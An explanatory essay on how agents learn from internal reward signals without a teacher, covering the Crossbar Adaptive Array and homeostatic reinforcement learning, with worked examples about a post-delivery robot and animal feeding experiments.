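# Self-learning without external teacher marks: how internal reward signals link an agent's actions to beneficial outcomes

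## What does an agent learn from when nobody marks its actions?

Self-learning is learning in which nobody outside the learner gives it the right answers or judges its actions. Animals do much of their learning this way, and so do machines that work where no person is watching. Such a learner can still use changes it measures in itself, such as a drop in hunger, a gain in battery charge or greater confidence in a guess. Psychologists and computer scientists have long studied how these changes can steer a learner towards the actions that benefited it.

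Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error. The learner is called an *agent*, which means anything that senses its situation and chooses what to do. One example is a robot that carries post around an office building and has to keep its own battery charged. At every junction of corridors, the robot picks an *action*, left or right. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick, and the rule can involve probabilities, such as going left seven times in ten at a given junction. Learning means changing the policy in response to experience.

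A *reward* is a number that follows an action and rates how things went. Let the robot's reward be the change in its charge, in percentage points. At one junction the charger lies to the left, three stretches of corridor away. Each stretch costs the robot one point, and docking adds 50. To the right there is only a dead end by the photocopier. A robot that considered nothing beyond its next reward would have no ground for choosing, since it loses one point either way. Agents in reinforcement learning therefore aim at the total of their future rewards, and they usually count a reward for less the further off it lies. If the coming rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, this discounted total is

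r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of an action is the total that the agent expects after taking it. With γ at 0.9, turning left and carrying on to the charger has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 36.45, or about 33.7. With γ at 0.5 the value drops to 4.5. With γ at 0 it is −1, and the charger might as well not exist.

### One wrong turn, three kinds of feedback

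Suppose the robot, with 30 percent of its charge left, turns right.

In supervised learning, a teacher tells the robot the correct action, "left", whichever way it went, because the answer depends on the junction and not on what the robot did there. The robot can fix its policy at once, without ever having seen the left-hand corridor. But the teacher must already know the correct action at every junction, in every condition in which the robot may arrive there.

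A person can give an external reward without knowing the correct action. When the building manager sees the robot head for the photocopier and sends it a score of −5, the manager only needs to know that this was bad, not where the robot should have gone. The robot also learns less. As Barto points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward evaluates the action taken without identifying the best action or showing the agent how to change. With two exits, the robot could guess the rest. With six, it would have five candidates left, and it could not even be sure that −5 was a poor score compared with what the other exits would earn. It has to try them and compare, but each time it tries an unknown corridor, it gives up the best route it knows. Pure supervised teaching never creates this conflict. Researchers call the source of the scores a critic rather than a teacher. Barto (2012) explains in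 *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a teacher would tell the agent what its action should have been, while a critic only scores it.

When no teacher or manager is around, the robot still has its battery gauge, which has just dropped from 30 to 29. The robot can feed this change into the same learning procedure as the −5. On this one step, the drop is a worse guide than the −5, because a left turn would also have lowered the reading by a point. The gauge distinguishes the two corridors only later, when the robot docks or runs flat. But it takes up nobody's time, gives a reading after every turn, and measures something that happened to the robot, regardless of what anyone thinks of the turn.

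An agent with no teacher can still have a designer, such as the engineer who fitted the gauge and decided that a rise in charge should count as good. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, observe that standard theory lets a model's designer fix in advance which outcomes earn reward, and so leaves open what reward is for a living being, which has no designer. They propose defining it by the fall in a bodily need. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, ask the same question about animals. Barto argues that because the theory takes the reward signal as given, researchers could develop it without settling how reward arises in any particular creature, and could then apply it to many kinds of problems. But taking the signal as given also means that a learning procedure can work perfectly on a badly chosen signal.

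### Where the inside begins

The word "internal" is confusing because the usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows rewards passing from the environment to the agent. In this diagram, every reward comes from outside the agent, even a robot's reading of its own battery level.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, consider the picture seriously misleading for anyone interested in animals. They redraw it with the environment in two parts. The external environment is the world beyond the animal's skin. The internal environment consists of systems inside the animal but outside the part that learns from reward, and it includes the critic, which is in the nervous system. The agent in the diagram is therefore only one component of the animal, and it issues decisions that muscles then carry out. Similarly, the post robot's agent is its learning program,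 while its battery, gauge and motors belong to its internal environment.

The redrawing depends on a distinction between rewards and reward signals. A reward is an object that an animal will come back for, such as food. The reward signal is the activity that the food sets off in the animal's brain. This distinction lets Singh and colleagues say that the sources of *all* of an animal's reward signals are internal to it. In Barto's examples, a pat on the head triggers a reward signal through the senses, water does so only in combination with thirst, and a pleasant memory may do so with no help from the outside world.

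Read strictly, this seems to remove the distinction between external rewards and internal reward signals, because even the manager's −5 has to pass through the robot's circuits before it can change anything. But the two still differ in whether someone judges the action. Praise and water in a dry mouth both come from outside a child, but only praise carries someone's assessment of what the child did. By this test, a gain in charge is an internal reward signal even though the current comes from a wall socket, because no one assigns it as a score for the robot's turns. The manager's −5 is an external reward wherever the robot stores it, because it carries the manager's assessment.

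Yoshida and colleagues advise against taking the words "internal" and "external" too literally, since the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. Engineers also combine the two kinds of signal on purpose. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent with one loop for sensing and acting on the world, and an "internal environment" that generates a motivational signal. This signal grows with the agent's internal deficit and changes its sensitivity to reward. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes tracking variables that the agent's own actions affect, such as available energy, heat and motor strain, and subtracting a penalty from its reward when they leave their preferred ranges. The stated hope is that success at a task could then never make up for internal breakdown, but subtraction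 alone does not ensure this. A task reward of 10 minus a penalty of 3 is still 7, so the penalty would have to rise very steeply near the danger point or be replaced by a hard limit.

"Internal" also does not mean the same as "intrinsic". Intrinsic motivation is reward for an activity such as exploring or learning, apart from any specific outcome it brings. Singh and colleagues show that intrinsic rewards can depend partly on the external environment, and other rewards partly on the internal one. Food is the standard example of an outcome worth working for, but how rewarding an animal finds it depends on how full the animal is. The rhesus monkeys that the psychologist Harry Harlow described in 1950 worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no prize on offer, and at least part of their enjoyment came from the puzzles in the cage. The post robot's reward for gaining charge is internal but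 not intrinsic.

### How outside feedback fails

A prompt and correct mark from a teacher carries more information than a gauge, and an agent that could always get one would need little else. But marks from outside fail in three ways, and the post robot can encounter all three.

Rewards may be sparse. Suppose the manager sends +1 when the robot docks and 0 at all other times, and the route to the charger passes ten junctions with two exits each. A robot choosing at random will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. Every other attempt earns zero, whether the first wrong turn came at the first junction or the last, so the robot has no basis for preferring one turn to another.

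Feedback may be delayed. If the manager scores every turn but each score arrives an hour late and without a label, the robot gets plenty of feedback but can't tell which turn earned which score. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. Feedback is often both delayed and sparse, as when a robot's battery runs out at four o'clock because of a turn it took at three. But if one turn in a thousand got an instant score, the feedback would be sparse without being late.

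The marks may also be unreliable, and the effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose the manager means to send +1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, but presses the wrong button one time in five. Left turns still average +0.6 and right turns −0.6, so the robot still learns to turn left, though it needs more trials. But if a clerk near the photocopier rewards every right turn because they like to see the robot go by, more trials strengthen the robot's preference for the wrong corridor.

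An internal reward signal removes the agent's dependence on a person watching it, but the other difficulties remain. A robot's battery gauge gives a reading at every step, but the one large gain in charge comes at the end of a long route, so a robot that has never reached the charger has no evidence of that gain. Gauges also drift, which makes their readings less accurate.

### Two links

For the robot to learn from its battery reading which of its turns helped it, two links seem necessary. The robot's actions must change the reading (the *link from action to signal*), and the reading must rise when, and only when, the robot is better off by the standard that matters (the *link from signal to benefit*).

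A robot can be built so that its actions don't affect its reward signal. Suppose a technician replaces its battery at two every morning, wherever the robot is. The battery reading jumps to 100, and the robot is better off. But if the robot was in a cupboard at the time, its learning procedure will credit being in the cupboard. Over enough nights these coincidences cancel out and the robot has no preference, which is accurate because its actions never affected whether it got a new battery.

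A battery gauge that infers charge from voltage alone can break the link between the reward signal and the benefit. Voltage sags while the motors draw current and recovers when they stop, so the gauge immediately shows a gain every time the robot halts. A robot that has not yet found the charger can therefore learn to stand still in a corridor while its electronics slowly drain the battery. Something similar happens in animals. Singh and colleagues recall that animals with no unmet need will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain, and Barto also mentions addictive drugs. The animal's own behaviour triggers the reward signal without helping to meet any bodily need.

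These cases suggest that an internal reward signal is worth learning from only if it has both links, but that claim needs testing, and there are reasons to doubt that either link is necessary. The robot with the nightly battery swap, for example, might learn to predict the swap and put off its longest rounds until afterwards. It would then have gained something from a signal it could not influence. A defender of the claim could reply that the reading taught the robot *when* charge comes, and that something else had to show it what to do about that.

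The link from signal to benefit seems weaker. A robot with a built-in reward for entering unfamiliar corridors will mostly find corridors without a charger, so its reward keeps rising while its battery runs down. Yet it will probably find the charger sooner than a robot that waits for its charge to go up. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore a new space than eat, and Singh and colleagues think it likely that evolution made exploring rewarding because it was beneficial over many generations. If so, a signal may be a good guide to benefit over a lifetime even if it is a poor one on a given day, and "when, and only when" is too strict a condition.

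Whether an agent's actions are beneficial also depends on whose standard is used. A post robot that never leaves its charger keeps its battery full but delivers no post, so it does very well by the standard of its own survival and fails by its owner's. A counterexample to the claim must therefore specify the standard first. It must then present an agent whose signal lacks one of the links, but whose actions still improve by that standard because of what the agent learned from the signal.

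## Can a machine learn with no external reward at all?

If nobody outside an agent scores its actions, some part of the agent has to. Harry Klopf, a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory, applied this idea to individual neurons. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972), he argued that animals try to maximise the excitation of their neurons minus the inhibition. He rejected the assumption that their main goal is homeostasis, a steady state of the body, and called any system that tries to maximise something a *heterostat*. Klopf equated excitation with pleasure and inhibition with pain, so in his theory every neuron seeks pleasure and avoids pain.

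In the theory, each neuron learns from the signals it receives in the second or so after it fires. Excitatory synapses push a neuron towards firing, and inhibitory synapses hold it back. If more excitation arrives after the neuron fires, it strengthens the excitatory synapses that made it fire, so it becomes more likely to fire when the same inputs return. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory synapses that were active when it fired, so it becomes less likely to fire in response to those inputs. The same burst of excitation can reward one firing and help trigger the next, which Klopf thought would let neurons link events into chains.

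Klopf admitted that he reached this theory by a loose argument. Brains resemble societies, so neurons may resemble people, and since people seek happiness, according to Aristotle, perhaps neurons do too. He pursued the idea because it seemed to explain experiments on conditioning and on electrically polarised brain tissue.

Even if neurons do learn this way, the animal benefits only if excitation arrives when things are going well for it. Klopf proposed that the limbic system and hypothalamus send out excitation when the animal's decisions lead towards homeostasis and inhibition when they lead away. He explained epilepsy as a case in which these signals come from the wrong place. Diseased tissue sends abnormal excitation or inhibition to healthy neurons nearby, which adapt to it by the usual rule and become over- or underactive in turn, so normal learning makes the patient worse.

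### The Crossbar Adaptive Array

By 1980 Klopf was a programme officer at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, which funded a small neural network group at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. Bozinovski and Bozinovska (2009), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence toward Engineered Psychology*, recall his motto, "goal-seeking systems from goal-seeking components". The group included Andrew Barto, then a postdoctoral researcher, and the graduate students Richard Sutton and Stevo Bozinovski. In 1981 Bozinovski designed a network called the Crossbar Adaptive Array (CAA). In a keynote paper for its 35th anniversary, he describes two problems behind the design: how a neural network could learn from delayed reinforcement, and how a system could learn with no external reinforcement.

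The group's other design, the Actor/Critic, received a reward from its environment and kept two memories, one for evaluating situations and one for choosing actions. The CAA had a single memory, and its only input was the current situation. Bozinovski and Bozinovska trace the difference partly to the mazes the designers had in mind. The Actor/Critic work started from laboratory mazes with food in one place, while Bozinovski was thinking of the game Dungeons and Dragons, where a player meets many pleasant and unpleasant things on the way to one goal. They also write that in 1981 only the CAA solved both of the group's test problems, a maze and balancing an inverted pendulum, though this account comes from the CAA's own inventor.

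The memory is a table with a column for each situation and a row for each action. The cell w(a, j) holds the agent's current inclination to take action a in situation j. Petruseva (2008), in *Emotion Learning*, sets out the loop that changes these cells:

1. In situation j, the agent adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each cell in the column, and takes the action with the highest total.
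2. It perceives the situation k that results.
3. It computes an evaluation of k, written v(k), from the cells in column k.
4. It adds that evaluation to the cell for the action it has just taken, so that w(a, j) becomes w(a, j) + v(k). Then it carries on from k.

Bozinovski called v(k) an emotion, though it is only a number with three possible values: 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. Bozinovski (2000), in *Artificial Emotion and Emotion Learning*, treats emotions as value judgements in this sense and uses the architecture to train a simulated robot goalkeeper.

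To get v(k), the agent adds up the cells in column k and keeps only the sign of the total. A plain sum would make the agent too cautious. Suppose a junction has three exits, one leading to the charger (1) and two to a staircase (−1 each). The sum is −1, so the agent would learn to avoid a junction from which it can reach its goal. To prevent this, Petruseva's version adds the number of bad exits back to the sum when there are at least as many bad exits as good ones and at least one exit isn't bad. The junction then scores −1 + 2 = 1 and counts as good. If all three exits lead to the staircase, the correction doesn't apply and the junction counts as bad, so a bad value spreads back to a place only when all its exits are bad.

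### Three situations in a row

The post robot starts in a lobby, and a corridor leads from there to the charger. In each place the robot can go forward or back, though going back in the lobby leaves it in the lobby. Its memory table starts with 0 in every cell for the lobby and the corridor, and 1 in both cells for the charger. The table therefore marks the charger as good before the robot has ever been charged.

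On its first run, the robot has no preference, so it moves at random. Suppose it goes forward into the corridor. The corridor's cells add up to 0, so the evaluation is 0. The robot adds 0 to the lobby's "forward" cell and learns nothing from that step. Then it goes forward again and reaches the charger. The cells there add up to 2, and the evaluation is the sign of 2, which is 1, so the corridor's "forward" cell rises from 0 to 1.

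The robot begins its second run in the lobby, still without a preference. When it next enters the corridor, the cells there add up to 1 (1 + 0 = 1), so the corridor now counts as good. The robot adds 1 to the lobby's "forward" cell.

| | Lobby, "forward" | Corridor, "forward" | Charger, both cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

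From the third run on, the robot goes straight to the charger, although no one has ever told it that it did well. The "forward" cells lead the "back" cells by 1, and random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 can't overturn a lead of that size. The corridor became rewarding because it leads to a primary reward, and it could then reward the move that led to it. Psychologists call this *secondary reinforcement*.

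Value moves back by one situation per run, so a row of ten situations needs nine successful runs. But before this can start, the robot has to reach the charger by luck. Petruseva cites a 1991 analysis by Steven Whitehead, in which the number of moves a random search takes to find the goal could grow exponentially with the number of situations. Whitehead added a mentor who watches the learner and rewards its latest moves, which cut the growth to linear at most. The CAA has no mentor, so in a large maze it may need a very large number of moves to find the goal.

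### Long routes and growing numbers

The rule has no built-in preference for a shorter route. Suppose the lobby has two exits, the robot can't turn round on the way, and the left exit leads to the charger through one corridor while the right exit leads there through two. Once the first corridor on each side counts as good, either exit earns the same 1, because the evaluation doesn't record how far away the charger is.

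The shorter route has an advantage, because value takes two trips to spread back to the lobby on the left and three on the right. If the robot picks exits at random, value reaches the lobby from the left first 11 times in 16. The other 5 times, the robot settles on the longer route and never tries the left exit again, because its random numbers are too small to change its choice.

Bozinovski's solution was to repeat the learning. In each learning period, the agent learns one path, notes its length, then wipes its table and starts again. It keeps only the shortest path so far and passes that path's length on to the next "generation". Given unlimited time, it will find the best route. However, Petruseva calculates that the number of learning periods grows exponentially with the number of situations, because the agent has to work through all the possible paths.

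Her own algorithm changes the evaluation. The agent tries every action from the starting place, then every action from the places one step away, then two, and so on. Each new place gets a score equal to its distance from the start, and bad places get −100. When the agent finds the goal, it traces its path back to the start and marks each action along it with 100. The work grows at most in proportion to the number of situations, but the agent must keep returning to earlier places to try their other exits, which uses up battery power on a real robot.

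Petruseva presents this count of steps from the start as a more informative emotion, which is odd because it doesn't measure whether a place is good for the agent. A dead end ten steps from the start scores 10, while a charger three steps away scores 3. The agent still benefits because the count keeps its search in order, but it also has to recognize the goal and couldn't have chosen a route by the count alone.

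Bozinovski and Bozinovska instead subtract the effort of an action from the evaluation of the situation it leads to. If both exits lead to situations evaluated at 1, and the left takes an effort of 0.2 and the right 0.6, their values are 0.8 and 0.4. This helps when the effort differs at the first step. With only three levels of evaluation, a long climb in the second corridor would still not affect the agent's choice in the lobby.

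The cells also have no upper limit. Taking the sign keeps every evaluation between −1 and 1, but the rule keeps adding evaluations for as long as the agent learns. After 100 trips down the corridor, its "forward" cell stands at 100. If the way forward then started leading to a staircase, the robot would have to go there about 100 times before it stopped choosing that way. Without the sign, the corridor's cell would reach 200 after 100 trips and the lobby's would reach 9,900, although the lobby is further from the charger. Petruseva's version of the original algorithm avoids most of this growth by stopping once value has reached the starting point, but a robot that has to keep learning all its life can't stop there. Temporal-difference learning doesn't have this problem when its settings are suitable, because it corrects an old estimate towards a new one instead of adding to it.

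### Has the reward only moved?

A sceptic will say that the CAA does have an external reward, which Bozinovski merely moved into the initial memory. If the charger's cells started at 0 instead of 1, every evaluation would be 0, every update would add 0, and the robot would wander at random for ever. Everything it learns about good places derives from those two initial 1s, which it didn't come up with itself. A manager who sent +1 whenever the robot reached the charger could have taught it the same route.

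The theory's developers accept the facts behind this objection. They say the initial values come from a *genetic environment*, as opposed to the *behavioural environment* where the agent acts. Bozinovski and Bozinovska state that a genetically predefined value of a situation serves as the primary reinforcement. Ackovska (2010) writes in *Taxonomy of Learning Agents* that self-learning is possible only in a system with such built-in mechanisms. Evolution would have to supply them in an animal, while an engineer supplies them in a robot.

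They have to reply that the move matters, and it does. Whoever fills in the table rates a place before the robot has done anything, and doesn't specify how to get there. The engineer doesn't need to know the layout of the building or watch the robot learn. The robot works out for itself that it should go "forward" in the lobby, which wasn't in the initial table. The 1 at the charger is a primary reward but not a teacher's mark, because nobody is judging the robot's action. The CAA can therefore learn without external reward, but not without any primary reward.

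Moving the reward has a drawback that the objection leaves out. Petruseva writes that the initial memory will inform the agent properly *if* the genetic environment properly reflects what is desirable in the world. Suppose the owner moves the charger upstairs. The manager would stop sending +1 from the old spot, and a battery gauge would stop rising there, but the CAA's cells for that spot would still hold 1. The robot would go there, evaluate the bare wall as good, and add another 1 to the corridor's cell. A neutral result adds 0, so finding no charger doesn't lower any cell. The old spot's rating would fall only if the robot's moves from there led to places it rates as bad. Stepping back into the corridor also counts as good, so the robot could go back and forth between the two until its battery ran out.

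### Building a reward from a goal

In *Learning Without External Reward* (2018), Haibo He and Xiangnan Zhong note that engineers usually write rewards by hand. An engineer may use 0 for success and −1 for failure, add a middle grade such as −0.4, or write a quadratic function of the system's states and actions. All of these require someone to know in advance how good each result is. He and Zhong wanted an agent that would need only the final goal.

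At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment but receives no signal about whether its last action was good. It computes its own reward, s, from the state and the action. This value is random at first because the agent hasn't yet learned what to reward. With experience, it compares the effects of its actions with the goal and adjusts how it computes s. It also learns to choose actions that maximise the discounted total of these rewards, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does with the rewards it receives from outside.

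He and Zhong tried the method on a triple-link inverted pendulum, which has three rods, hinged end to end, that must stay upright on a moving cart. Eight numbers describe the system at any moment: the position of the cart, the angles of the three rods, and the speeds at which these four quantities are changing. This is a much harder control problem than a row of three rooms, because a push on the cart disturbs all three rods at once, and an action that straightens one can topple another. He and Zhong present the case study as showing that the method is effective.

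Balancing also suits a reward built from a goal, because the controller starts near the state it is supposed to reach and can use its distance from upright as feedback at every step. The CAA has no such feedback. Until value has spread, it values all neutral places equally, however near the goal they are. A goal-based reward might work less well for the post robot than for the pendulum. If the charger is two metres away behind a wall and the only door is at the far end of the hall, a reward for closeness would keep the robot pressed against the wall. An agent that learns its own reward could in principle learn to score the door higher, but it would probably need to reach the charger a few times first.

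The sceptic's objection applies here too, since He and Zhong give their agent its goal. However, they no longer need to assign a number to every outcome short of that goal. This saves work for an engineer who can specify the goal exactly, as one can when the goal is three upright rods. It helps less when the goal is to keep a robot in good condition for years, because somebody would first have to say which measurements count as good condition, and how much a shortfall in one matters compared with a shortfall in another.

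## How does a bodily need become a reward signal?

Animals also have to weigh one shortage against another, such as hunger against thirst. The psychologist Clark Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) gave the classic account of how such shortages produce rewards. In his drive-reduction theory, a need arises when the body departs from its best state, and it creates a *drive*, an urge to restore that state. Whatever reduces the drive is rewarding, so a food pellet rewards a hungry rat by meeting its need for food. This was psychology's leading theory of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s. It makes homeostasis the main source of reward, the view Klopf later rejected.

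Critics of Hull's theory had good counterexamples. Animals eat and drink before their bodies run short of anything. Money and a light that predicts food both become rewarding, though neither relieves a need by itself. Rats that quickly learned to run down an alley for a drink of milk did not learn to run when experimenters delivered the milk straight into their stomachs. The theory also did not explain how a hungry animal learns which actions lead to food.

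*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) rebuilt Hull's theory on reinforcement learning. Reward is defined as Hull proposed, and an ordinary learning algorithm learns how to earn it. This answers the objection about money and lights, because value spreads back from a primary reward to whatever predicts it, as it did from the charger to the corridor. The other objections depend on exactly how the body computes its reward.

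### One number for a whole body

Keramati and Gutkin treat each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, as one dimension of a *homeostatic space*. The body's condition at any moment is a point H in this space, and its ideal condition is another point, the *setpoint*. Let x₁ be the distance of the first quantity from its ideal level, x₂ the distance of the second, and so on. The drive combines these distances into one number:

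D(H) = (x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

A meal or any other outcome shifts the body by some amount K, from H to H + K. Its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With one need and both exponents at 1, the drive is the distance from the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is 100 units of energy and a meal provides 30. For an animal at level 60, the meal reduces the distance from 40 to 10, so the reward is +30. For an animal at level 90, the same meal overshoots the setpoint and increases the distance from 10 to 20, so the reward is −10. Several earlier models multiplied a food's reward by the animal's hunger, so a hungry animal got more reward for every extra bite, however large the meal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, any food that takes the animal further past the setpoint reduces the meal's reward.

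Keramati and Gutkin require the exponents to satisfy n > m > 1, as n = 4 and m = 2 do. With these values, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall. The 30-unit meal gives a reward of 1,600 − 100 = 1,500 at level 60 and 3,600 − 900 = 2,700 at level 40, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Hungrier rats do work harder for it. The animal also prefers a certain amount of food to a gamble with the same average: at level 60, a certain 20 units gives a reward of 1,200, while an even chance of 40 units or nothing gives only 800 on average. Other needs reduce the reward for food. If the animal at level 60 is also 60 units short of water, the reward for the meal drops from 1,500 to about 338, which fits experiments in which thirst made animals respond less for food. None of these effects occurs when both exponents are 1.

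The published conditions on the exponents don't agree. The theory's first version, Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), gives m > n > 2. That can't be right, because with n = 3 and m = 4 a meal would be worth less to a hungrier animal. The 2014 paper corrects this but states that the drive becomes ordinary straight-line distance when m = n = 1, which is true only for a single need. For several needs, the condition is m = n = 2, as the 2011 paper states.

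The formula also has no weights for each need, so how much a degree of fever counts against a gram of sugar depends on the choice of units. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that evolution determined the setpoint and the exponents in animals.

### Why seeking relief keeps the body steady

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent doesn't benefit from repeatedly creating a need just to be rewarded for relieving it, provided that the agent discounts its future rewards. With such discounting, the post robot would not gain by running its battery down on purpose, even though each recharge would then earn a large reward.

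Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted total of the rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears here twice, as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which add up to −(1 − γ)D₁. Each later drive also appears twice, and collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive as long as γ is below 1. It can therefore raise its total reward only by lowering the sum in the last bracket, the discounted total of its future deviations from the setpoint. So the policy that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its setpoint, with near moments counting more than distant ones. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, where the final drive is zero.

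Suppose an animal's energy level is 60 and it can reach 100 in two ways, one of which nearly starves it first. In this example, the drive is simply the distance between the animal's current level and 100.

| Path | Levels | Rewards | Total with γ = 0.9 | Total with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60, 100, 100, 100 | +40, 0, 0 | 40 | 40 |
| By way of 20 | 60, 20, 60, 100 | −40, +40, +40 | 28.4 | 40 |

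Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero and all the drives along the way cancel out. The total is then the starting drive minus the final drive, so the animal has no reason to avoid level 20. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk where climbs and descents offset each other, so only the start and finish matter.

They conclude that animals must discount future reward to stay stable, and they offer this as an explanation of why animals discount, but the argument shows only that an agent needs discounting if its reward is the *change* in its drive. If the agent received a penalty equal to the drive itself at every step, the penalties would total 0 on the direct path and 80 + 40 = 120 on the detour, so it would prefer the direct path even without discounting. Discounting also protects the animal only weakly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the detour through near-starvation reduces its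 total discounted reward by only 1.2 points out of 40.

### Acting before the need arises

The formula also explains why animals sometimes correct a need they don't yet have, one of the facts that troubled Hull. Alcohol cools the body. In an experiment Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after the same distinctive cue. Their temperature fell well below normal on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared.

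Keramati and Gutkin simulated this by giving agents a choice at the cue between starting a warming response and doing nothing. The alcohol followed an hour later either way. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of the changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Warming up early moves the body away from its setpoint, which lowers the reward, but it also makes the later drop in temperature smaller. The agents came to prefer warming, and the drop shrank from trial to trial. When the alcohol stopped coming, they overheated, as the rats had.

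A simple example shows why warming up early is better. Say a cue signals that body temperature will fall by 2 degrees one step later and then return to normal, and the drive is the square of the deviation. If the animal does nothing, its drive is 0 and then 4. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, it is 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, so its drive is 1 both times. With γ at 0.9, the total discounted reward is −0.36 for doing nothing and −0.19 for warming. If the drive were the plain distance instead of the square, doing nothing would be slightly better, at −0.18 against −0.19, so anticipation depends on the exponents in the drive as well as on discounting.

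The simulated agents had only two options, and Keramati and Gutkin fixed the strength of the warming response beforehand. The result shows that this kind of reward is enough to teach the response, but not that rats learn it this way. One of the paper's predictions would be a better test. In a rival theory, predictive homeostasis, such responses are reflexes triggered by a cue. Keramati and Gutkin expect that animals can also learn a deliberate action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

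### Judging a meal by its taste

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what a meal will do to its body. A real animal finds out only after digestion, which can take hours, and by then it has done many other things. Yet dopamine neurons, the brain cells that probably carry the learning signal, respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the animal estimates the meal's effect from its taste, smell and other sensory properties. This estimate replaces K in the reward formula, while the body still changes by the true K.

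This explains why the rats wouldn't run for milk delivered into their stomachs. Milk that an animal can't taste has an estimated effect of zero, so it produces no reward. An experiment from 1969 separates reward from the relief of thirst more cleanly. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they were no longer thirsty. The second group did not switch, though the water would have helped them just as much. When animals got water by both routes at once, they stopped after the same total amount, however it was divided. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents behaved the same way, because their reward depends on the estimated effect of the water, while their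 thirst depends on how much water they actually receive.

The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body steady now holds only if the estimates are right on average. Suppose an animal at level 90 finds a food that tastes like 10 units but delivers 30. It expects a reward of +10, eats, and ends up at 120, further from its setpoint than when it started. The animal will make the same mistake at the next meal if the taste stays misleading.

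For foods rich in fat, sugar or salt, Keramati and Gutkin model the error as a bonus, T, which the animal receives on top of the fall in drive, whether or not it is hungry. When the drive is the square of the deviation and each bite supplies K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K, or as making the animal misread its body as T/2K units hungrier than it is. With 5-unit bites and a bonus of 100, the shift is 10 units, so the animal eats as though its setpoint were 110 instead of 100. In the simulations, agents that started 50 units short settled at the setpoint on ordinary food and above it on rich food with the same nutritional content. Given a choice, they preferred the rich food. Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus by hand, guided by experiments in which stimulating certain opioid receptors in the brain made animals eat more high-fat food. Their simulation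 shows what such a bonus would do, but it can't be evidence that animals have one.

The theory has more trouble explaining sweeteners such as saccharin, which animals seek out even though they contain no calories and so reduce no need. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the sweet taste misleads the animal into expecting nutrition. If a hungry animal estimates that it will get 20 units of nutrition but gets 0, it receives the reward for 20 units and stays as hungry as before. This account fits the rest of the model and also explains why the appeal of a taste depends on hunger.

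Making reward depend on an animal's estimate of a food's benefit makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can explain the appeal of any useless food by assuming a large enough estimate. A fair test depends on where the estimate comes from. If animals learn it, saccharin should lose its appeal as they discover that it doesn't feed them, but if evolution fixed it, the appeal could last a lifetime. Keramati and Gutkin allow for both, so either result would fit their theory.

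They say their theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, and they list novelty and company among those that seem not to. The theory therefore doesn't explain why a hungry rat might explore instead of eating.

### Bodies that run down by themselves

An agent that learns about its own body by trial and error risks dying, because some bodily states are fatal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could move its internal state one unit up or down at each step, starting 30 units from the setpoint with no prior knowledge. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely, and each one brings a punishment that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. The result is less reassuring for real animals, because the simulated agent could always step back, while a starving animal can't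 add a unit of energy at will and its reserves fall while it looks for food.

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that in the original theory the body stays as it is when the agent does nothing. Such an agent would need to reach its setpoint only once and could then stop acting for good. In their version time runs continuously, and the body drifts whether the agent acts or not. The proof survives the change. If J is the discounted total of all future drive, the value of a policy is

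V = D + ln(γ) × J

where D is the present drive. Because ln(γ) is negative for any γ below 1, the policy with the highest value is still the one with the least deviation.

They tested this on a simulated agent in a closed space with several resources at fixed spots. The agent knew how far it was from each setpoint but not how its body worked, so it had to learn what its actions did to it. It could walk, run, eat and sleep. Tired muscles first stopped it from running and then from walking, and after too long without sleep it could only sleep. By the end of training, it predicted the least future deviation from its setpoints for places near whichever resource it lacked, so it had in effect learned a map of the space for each need.

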